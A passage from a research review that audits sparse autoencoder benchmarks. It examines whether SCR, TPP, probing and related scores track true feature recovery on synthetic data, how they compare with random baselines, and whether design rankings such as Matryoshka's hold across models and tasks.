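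The test saturates, so it can identify a bad SAE but does little to distinguish a decent one from a good one. With k = 16, accuracy on single features is above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their GT-MCC ranges from 0.56 to 0.79.

#### TPP

At N = 10, TPP is uncorrelated with GT-MCC and has a strong negative correlation with GT-F1. The positive correlations with GT-MCC at larger N may come largely from L0. On this benchmark, GT-MCC tends to rise with L0 and GT-F1 tends to fall, so any score that rose with L0 would correlate positively with GT-MCC and negatively with GT-F1, as TPP does. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that TPP favored high L0 more than other scores did on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin does not report correlations among SAEs with the same L0, which would be more useful for comparing designs.

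TPP also tracked GT-MCC more closely on features the SAEs were too small to learn, with correlations of +0.42 at N = 10 and +0.75 at N = 100. He suspects TPP is responding to latents that mix these features with others.

However, TPP's failure at N = 10 may be specific to this dataset. Chanin repeated the test on three altered versions of SynthSAEBench, in which features were half as frequent, 1.5 times as frequent, or more variable in strength. On panels that also included a perfect SAE and deliberately damaged ones, the correlation between TPP and GT-MCC was 0.65 to 0.77 for the altered versions and 0.18 for the original.

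#### SCR

SCR tracks recovery fairly well with N = 10, but with N = 500 better SAEs tend to score lower. The correlation is already −0.31 at N = 50.

Chanin also built a perfect SAE, whose 4,096 latents have exactly the right directions and fire exactly when their features are present. It scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs when ten latents were ablated (N = 10). The fixed number of ablations may explain this. If the misleading cue is a single feature, the perfect SAE represents it with one latent, so the other nine ablations can only remove unrelated features. In an SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents, all ten ablations would help remove it.

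The same problem gets worse at N = 500, which is an eighth of the latents in these SAEs. In an SAE with 65k latents, 500 would be less than 1% of the total, so the exact N at which the correlation turns negative may not apply to real SAEs.

Chanin gives two further reasons to distrust SCR at N = 10. The first is that the result depends on the batch size used to train the probes. On a panel that included the perfect and damaged SAEs, the correlation with GT-MCC was 0.72, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.54 for batch sizes of 8, 16, 32 and 64. The correlation was highest at SAEBench's default of 16 and much lower only at 64.

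The correlation among trained SAEs also ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across the altered versions of the benchmark. Chanin considers this range too wide to be sampling noise, but each version had only five trained SAEs. If the true correlation were 0.65 every time, a sample of five would give −0.10 or less about one time in ten. The variation is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that SCR fails on some kinds of data.

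Chanin recommends avoiding SCR altogether. The synthetic evidence supports this when N is 50 or more, but at N = 10, SCR correlates with GT-MCC about as strongly as one-latent sparse probing, which he recommends.

### Scores that fall during training

On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin could not measure recovery, but he could check whether scores improve as training proceeds. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentangle all rose for each of his four long training runs. SCR and TPP often fell. The table gives the change per billion tokens, after the first 100 million, for three of the four SAEs:

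| | BatchTopK, k = 50 | BatchTopK, k = 100 | Matryoshka, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, N = 10 | −0.065 | −0.033 | +0.005 |
| SCR, N = 50 | −0.077 | −0.066 | −0.025 |
| SCR, N = 500 | −0.038 | −0.060 | −0.066 |
| TPP, N = 10 | +0.010 | +0.028 | +0.025 |
| TPP, N = 50 | −0.048 | −0.029 | −0.021 |
| TPP, N = 500 | −0.030 | −0.062 | −0.026 |

At a rate of −0.065, the SCR score of the BatchTopK SAE with k = 50 falls by about 0.09 by the end of its 1.5 billion tokens. This is roughly three times the smallest difference that can be reliably detected by comparing two single evaluations.

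The slopes compare partly trained SAEs with fully trained ones and leave out the untrained SAE, so they don't establish Chanin's claim that the decline at N = 500 implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. At N = 10, an SAE with random weights scores about zero on both SCR and TPP, well below a trained one on SCR.

Increasing absorption could still explain some of the declines. The synthetic results make this less likely at N = 500, where SAEs known to be better get lower SCR scores. They leave the question open at N = 10, where SCR tracked recovery reasonably well and fell only for the two BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin's synthetic tests use only finished SAEs. Scoring SAEs at several points during training on SynthSAEBench would test this directly, because GT-MCC and GT-F1 would show whether quality was falling too.

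### Random SAEs

A score is also easier to interpret when researchers know what an untrained SAE would get. Shuffling the decoder had already shown that scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability don't depend on the directions that latents write. As a stricter control, Chanin randomized all the weights of the 16k Gemma Scope SAE and set one threshold for all its latents, so that L0 stayed at about 125. He used a reduced version of the tests, with three runs each.

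| Score | Trained SAE | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.002 |

The random SAE scored lower than the trained one on every metric, but its 0.744 on sparse probing could easily be mistaken for the score of a weak but working SAE. Among thousands of random latents, some will correlate with almost any concept. If guessing scores 0.5, the random SAE's gain over guessing is about two-thirds of the trained SAE's. The random SAE's interpretability score of 0.694 is close to the 0.71 that a judge would get by always answering that the latent doesn't fire.

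The random SAE scored near zero on SCR and TPP, the two metrics that Chanin advises against. For TPP, the evidence is weak because the trained SAE's score of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029. Still, Chanin's result suggests that the untrained SAE in Karvonen and colleagues' test scored relatively well on TPP because its L0 was very high.

#### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues asked how much of an SAE has to be learned for it to score well. They trained SAEs normally except for one part, which they fixed at or near random values:

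- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the latents' thresholds and the decoder.

The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. Where Korznikov and colleagues tried two kinds of random starting values, it includes only the kind they used in their main results.

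| | Variance explained | Sparse probing, k = 1 | Sparse probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs and that a good score doesn't prove an SAE has learned meaningful features.

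The claim that the baselines match the trained SAE is too strong, because no single baseline matches it on every score. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE with the best baseline for each score, which is the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for RAVEL. Across all the models and layers tested, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

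The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds, because a latent can learn a good deal about a feature without matching its direction exactly. Korznikov and colleagues calculate only that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction. If a starting direction r is at right angles to a feature f, and both have length one, then the direction 0.8r + 0.6f also has length one, stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with f. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training does not restrict the encoder in this way.

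A frozen decoder is also a weak baseline for sparse probing, because probing uses only the encoder. A frozen encoder is a better one. With k = 5, the SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.731, compared with 0.849 for the trained SAE. Chanin's random SAE scored 0.744, compared with 0.858 for his trained one. Two teams found nearly the same floor with different SAEs, so any probing score on this model should be judged by its distance from about 0.74, not from 0.5.

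The RAVEL comparisons between baselines and fully trained SAEs are weak evidence either way outside layer 12, because the SAEs barely succeeded at the task. They scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, and an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new design also train all three baselines on the same data, with several seeds. This is good advice even for readers who doubt the paper's stronger conclusion, because the gap between the new design's score and the baselines' scores shows how much of the score comes from learning.

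### What synthetic data can settle

SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a single direction and that activations are sums of such directions. SAEs make the same assumption, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a best case for them and argue that a design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is reasonable for failures but gives less support to rankings, because some concepts in language models may occupy curved surfaces, and a design that wins on single directions may not win on those. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also had to guess how many features to include, how deep to make the hierarchy and how strongly features should correlate, because nobody knows these values for a real model.

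The evidence is also partly circular. Matryoshka's success on SAEBench is cited as a sign that the synthetic data are realistic, and the audit then uses those data to judge SAEBench. Matryoshka leads on five SAEBench scores, but the audit rejects two of them, SCR and TPP.

Chanin wrote the audit alone, co-wrote SynthSAEBench and is an author of SAEBench, for which he and Demian Till built the absorption score. Karvonen and colleagues credit SCR and TPP to Adam Karvonen and Can Rager. Chanin's overlapping roles are no reason to dismiss the audit, since he has released his code and SAEs. His scores for a Gemma Scope SAE also agree with the published SAEBench results to within 0.012 on every metric he compared except SCR with N = 500, where the difference is 0.042.

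The audit leaves out the absorption score because Chanin considers it a test for one particular fault, not a measure of general quality. SynthSAEBench would be well suited to checking that score because its trees specify each feature's parent. A researcher could count how often a parent's latent fails to fire when a child is present, and compare that count with the absorption score.

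## Whether the rankings hold on other tasks and models

Matryoshka SAEs lead on absorption, SCR and TPP on both Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, a larger and newer model. Their lead on SCR disappears on the much smaller Pythia-160M, where their SCR score is below zero. They do worse than most other designs on probing tasks that use images. Studies that compare SAEs with simpler methods often test only one SAE design per model, so they can't show which design is best.

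### The missing lead on Pythia-160M

Karvonen and colleagues found that reconstruction followed the same trends in Pythia-160M as in Gemma-2-2B. The scores that rely on labelled concepts (SCR, TPP, sparse probing and absorption) followed different trends, and Matryoshka SAEs no longer had an advantage on SCR. They attribute this to the language model, not the SAEs, because the tests depend on the model robustly representing concepts such as spelling, professions and gender, which a small model probably doesn't do. They therefore treat Gemma-2-2B as the better guide to real use.

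If they are right, Matryoshka should keep its lead in models larger than Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia, every variant should do poorly on SCR, because there is little for any SAE to isolate.

Results from Ghosh and colleagues can be used to test both predictions, although they were studying how much training data SAEs need. They trained ReLU, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, layer 17 of Qwen3-8B and layer 6 of Pythia-160M. They mostly followed SAEBench's settings but used different training text. The table gives SCR with N = 20 for three of the designs, each trained once on 500 million tokens.

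| Model and dictionary size | Target L0 | Measured L0 | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k | 80 | 80–83 | 0.354 | 0.325 | 0.459 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k | 160 | 159–167 | 0.328 | 0.325 | 0.442 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k | 80 | 80–83 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.433 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k | 160 | 160–167 | 0.202 | 0.231 | 0.352 |
| Qwen3-8B, 65k | 80 | 86–88 | 0.180 | 0.206 | 0.372 |
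| Qwen3-8B, 65k | 160 | 171–179 | −0.012 | 0.158 | 0.323 |
| Pythia-160M, 16k | 80 | 118–138 | −0.184 | 0.204 | −0.187 |
| Pythia-160M, 16k | 160 | 194–217 | −0.308 | −0.119 | −0.167 |
| Pythia-160M, 65k | 80 | 268–322 | −0.061 | 0.162 | −0.154 |
| Pythia-160M, 65k | 160 | 362–410 | −0.271 | 0.046 | −0.386 |

The first prediction holds. On Qwen3-8B, Matryoshka scores at least 0.16 higher than both alternatives. Each cell has only one training run, so how much of this gap is due to chance is unknown, but it is several times the evaluation noise that Chanin measured for SCR on Gemma with N = 10.

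The second prediction fails. On Pythia, JumpReLU reaches an SCR score of 0.204, and all 12 ReLU SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on the full data score between 0.05 and 0.14. ReLU has the lowest SCR scores on Gemma, but it beats both BatchTopK and Matryoshka on Pythia. So Pythia must represent these concepts well enough for some SAEs to separate them.

Results from different amounts of training data support the same conclusion. The BatchTopK SAE with 16k latents and a target L0 of 80 scored 0.189 after training on 5 million tokens of Pythia's activations, and −0.184 after 500 million. The language model was the same both times, so weak concepts in it can't explain the drop.

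Another result from Karvonen and colleagues, on the larger Pythia-1B, makes their explanation less likely. Probes that read the model's activations directly were 94% accurate on the sparse-probing tasks. Probes on a copy with random weights were still 84% accurate, presumably because individual words reveal many of the answers. Pythia-160M may be worse than Pythia-1B, but professions and topics seem easy to read from even a poor representation.

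Sparsity explains at most part of the problem. The 65k SAEs on Pythia activate far more latents than intended, and at such high L0 values Matryoshka often loses its lead on Gemma too. But the 16k SAEs with a target L0 of 80 have actual L0 values of 118 to 138, well within the usual range, and Matryoshka still scores −0.187.

A negative SCR means that ablation made the probe worse at its real task, so the latents chosen for gender or sentiment must also have carried something the probe needed. One possible cause is a fault Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2, where TopK SAEs rebuilt very large activations from latents that partly cancel out, so removing one latent did unrelated damage. They found that a small L1 penalty largely prevented this. The same fault in Pythia would explain why ReLU, which has an L1 penalty, never scores below zero, but not why JumpReLU, which has no L1 penalty, also beats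 BatchTopK and Matryoshka. Training BatchTopK on Pythia with a small L1 penalty would test this explanation with little compute.

On Pythia, Matryoshka still has the least absorption in three of the four comparisons, so it keeps its main advantage in a small model even though it loses its SCR advantage.

### Layers and levels

The Gemma Scope SAEs all use JumpReLU, so the differences between their layers can't show whether the ranking of designs changes with depth. They do show that a test can fail to separate good designs from bad ones at some layers. At the last layer tested, every SAE scored near zero on unlearning.

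The best direct evidence on layers comes from Jin and colleagues, who found the least absorption in Matryoshka at both layer 12 and layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. Their one exception was Qwen3-8B, where all the designs had absorption below 0.01. Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs for Qwen3-8B had more absorption, with 0.12 and 0.13 for BatchTopK at the two L0 targets and 0.03 and 0.02 for Matryoshka. The exception therefore probably arose because Jin and colleagues' SAEs for that model had hardly any absorption to reduce.

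Only the order of designs can be compared across models, because the scores themselves depend heavily on the model. With 65k latents and a target L0 of 80, BatchTopK's TPP is 0.019 on Gemma and 0.247 on Qwen, but this doesn't mean its latents are 13 times better on Qwen. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs trained on the random-weight copy of Pythia-1B even scored higher on TPP than those trained on the real model. They warn that TPP measures changes in probe accuracy, which starts at different levels in different models.

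### Other tasks on Gemma-2-2B

Keeping the model fixed makes it easier to see the effect of the task. Ghosh and colleagues measured all eight SAEBench scores on Gemma-2-2B, including two for which there was little evidence about Matryoshka.

SAEBench ranked Matryoshka first on RAVEL. In the new runs, it wins only one of four comparisons (65k latents with a target L0 of 80), while BatchTopK wins both at 16k and JumpReLU wins the remaining one. The margins, between 0.006 and 0.023, are larger than RAVEL's evaluation noise, but differences between training seeds could easily produce them. The new runs use the same model, layer and test as SAEBench, so a change of training text alone may be enough to remove Matryoshka's lead on RAVEL.

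On unlearning, Matryoshka scores lower than both BatchTopK and JumpReLU in all four comparisons. With 65k latents and a target of 160, it scores 0.051, compared with 0.084 for BatchTopK and 0.308 for JumpReLU. But the unlearning score is erratic. Among SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, Matryoshka again came last of the three at 65k but first at 16k. These results give some reason to doubt that the SAEBench leader is the right choice for removing knowledge from a model, but not enough evidence to name a better one.

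Sparse probing also gives only weak support for a Matryoshka lead once ReLU is included. When each Matryoshka SAE on Gemma and Qwen is compared with the ReLU SAE of nearest L0, Matryoshka wins one of six comparisons and ties another. However, ReLU has the higher L0 in five of the six, sometimes by a wide margin, and most of the gaps are within evaluation noise.

#### The 113 probing tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues took the 16k-latent SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and tested them on different tasks, using the 113 datasets behind sae-probes. They compared eight designs, counting an original and an updated ReLU separately. They averaged the AUC of a 16-latent probe over all the datasets for each SAE, then kept the highest average among each design's L0 levels.

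Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the scatter was much larger than the improvement. There may have been a similar small improvement when training data was scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

This is a weak test of the ranking. With eight designs, even a correlation of 0.7 between release date and AUC would just miss the usual threshold for significance. A trend over time also can't show whether one particular design, such as Matryoshka, beats the others. Because Kantamneni and colleagues chose the L0 with the best test score, designs whose results vary more with L0 get a small advantage. They found no clear order among the designs, but that is little evidence against SAEBench's order.

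The rest of the paper tests whether SAE probes beat ordinary ones. It uses JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma-2-9B and TopK SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, so any difference between the two designs can't be separated from the difference between the models. Dictionary size mattered little, but SAEs with a higher L0 made better probes, which is one more reason to match L0 before comparing designs on these tasks.

#### Steering

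*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compares how SAEs rank on interpretability with how they rank on steering, which means changing what a model writes by turning latents up or down. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.30, which is the share of SAE pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, they agree on 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

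The agreement was strongest among very sparse SAEs, and it weakened and sometimes reversed as more latents became active. A researcher who picks the more interpretable of two SAEs for steering will choose the better one about two times in three on average, and less often when many latents are active. Since the pairs can differ in sparsity as well as design, this is better evidence for choosing an individual SAE than for ranking the variants.

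### Images and other data

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares SAE designs on two image models, CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, and two small language models, Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Small. All four models have 768 activations at the layer used. The SAEs in the table have 12,288 latents and an L0 of about 128, and each design was trained with three seeds.

The image columns average results over six classification datasets, and the text columns use the 113 sae-probes tasks. The image and text columns use different measures of accuracy, so only the order within a column matters. Each probe uses a single latent.

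| | CLIP | DINOv2 | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| TopK | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| BatchTopK | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Matryoshka | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Matching Pursuit is first or second on images but last on text. Matryoshka is last of these five on both image models but close to the leaders on text. Variation between seeds does not explain the gap of 0.06 between Matryoshka and ReLU on CLIP, since the standard deviations between seeds are 0.01 or less. With five latents per probe, the gap between Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit on CLIP grows from 0.07 to 0.11.

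Choi and colleagues' comparison does not establish the reason. Matryoshka pushes its early latents towards general concepts, which may be less useful for distinguishing narrow classes of image. Depth could also be responsible, because the image SAEs come from near the end of their models, while the text SAEs come from layer 9. The training settings may also have been poorly chosen, as in the synthetic experiment where Matryoshka came last with another team's settings.

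ReLU's ranking on Pythia-160M also differs between two studies that used different probing tasks. On SAEBench's original tasks, Ghosh and colleagues' ReLU SAEs beat the nearest BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs in all four settings. On the 113 tasks, ReLU ranks behind TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The studies also differ in layer, L0, dictionary size and probing method. The SAEBench probes average over all tokens, while the probes for the 113 tasks read only the last token. A ReLU latent that activates weakly on a concept throughout a text would do better under averaging.

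*Beyond SAEs* was written mainly to introduce ConSDL, a method that drops the encoder and works out the best activations for each input separately. ConSDL scores 0.52 on CLIP, higher than any SAE in the table, and 0.44 on DINOv2, about level with the best. On both language models it is level with most of the others. Its main advantage is consistency between training seeds. The older designs again rank differently on consistency depending on the measure. Matching Pursuit learns nearly the same directions every time, but its latents fire less consistently than those of ReLU and TopK, whose directions vary more.

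Choi and colleagues also found that how ReLU and TopK compare on synthetic data depends on the number of features. They generated 768-dimensional activations with about 60 features present at a time, all equally common, and scored each design by the cosine similarity between learned and true feature directions. With 3,072 features, both designs scored 0.98. With 9,216, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK only 0.23. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, by contrast, TopK recovered almost every feature when all were equally common. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, so we can't tell from either result which design should do better on one.

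### The order in each setting

The first three rows below come from Ghosh and colleagues' SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, with each ReLU SAE matched to the others by nearest L0. The last four come from Choi and colleagues and omit the newest designs. An empty cell means the study did not report that score.

| Setting | Absorption | SCR | TPP | Probing with one latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU | Matryoshka first, ReLU last | Matryoshka first, ReLU last | ReLU and Matryoshka ahead of the others |
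| Qwen3-8B | Matryoshka first, ReLU last | Matryoshka first | Matryoshka, BatchTopK, ReLU, JumpReLU | ReLU, then Matryoshka |
| Pythia-160M | Matryoshka first in three of four, ReLU last | JumpReLU and ReLU ahead of the others | Matryoshka and JumpReLU first in two each, ReLU last | ReLU first |
| Pythia-160M, 113 tasks | | | | BatchTopK, TopK and Matryoshka close; then ReLU; Matching Pursuit last |
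| GPT-2 Small, 113 tasks | | | | Four designs close; Matching Pursuit last |
| CLIP, images | | | | Matching Pursuit, ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka |
| DINOv2, images | | | | ReLU, Matching Pursuit, TopK level with BatchTopK, Matryoshka |

Matryoshka leads on absorption in all three language models, though it loses one comparison on Pythia-160M. ReLU leads or shares the lead on SAEBench's original probing tasks in all three, but it falls behind BatchTopK, TopK and Matryoshka on the 113 tasks with Pythia-160M.

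### What a transfer test requires

Ghosh and colleagues applied SAEBench's settings to a new model, but they scored the SAEs on SAEBench's own tasks and trained each one only once. Choi and colleagues used several seeds and tasks from outside SAEBench, but the tasks were all of one kind and the models were all small. A proper test of transfer would use a new model, several seeds and tasks from outside SAEBench.

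A test of whether the rankings hold would start by dividing the data into tuning tasks and held-out tasks. The division has to be by dataset, because SCR, TPP and sparse probing share biographies and product reviews. A team that tuned on SCR and then reported TPP would be testing on data it had already used for tuning. The 113 probing datasets could serve as held-out tasks once the team removes the seven that come from SAEBench. The absorption test needs new concepts instead of first letters. Karvonen and colleagues mention pairs such as India and Asia, or red and color, which would be suitable.

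The team would give every design the same number of tuning trials and fix all the settings, including the L0 values and the number of latents to ablate, before looking at any held-out score. It would then train new SAEs, with several seeds per design, on the original model and at least one other. Scoring the SAEs from each model on both sets of tasks would show whether a change in the rankings came from the tasks or from the model.

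The team should check that each test works on each model before ranking anything. For SCR, that means publishing the accuracies of the biased, ablated and ideal probes along with the final score. When the biased and ideal probes differ in accuracy by only 0.05, an ablation that lowers accuracy by 0.01 gives an SCR of −0.2, which looks like a serious failure. The three accuracies would also help explain why BatchTopK and Matryoshka do so badly on Pythia.

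A held-out task can expose a problem even when it closely resembles the tuning tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English. When they translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it fired on the English words rather than the concept. Testing several SAE designs on the same translated prompts would show whether any of them learns the more general concept.

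One new model is not enough, because if three designs finished in random order, the original winner would come first again one time in three. Using two models, three designs, two L0 values and five seeds would require 60 SAEs. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues report for 16k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, absorption, SCR, TPP and sparse probing together take 37 minutes per SAE. Scoring all 60 once would therefore take about 37 hours on one consumer graphics card, plus setup. A larger second model or bigger dictionaries would take longer.
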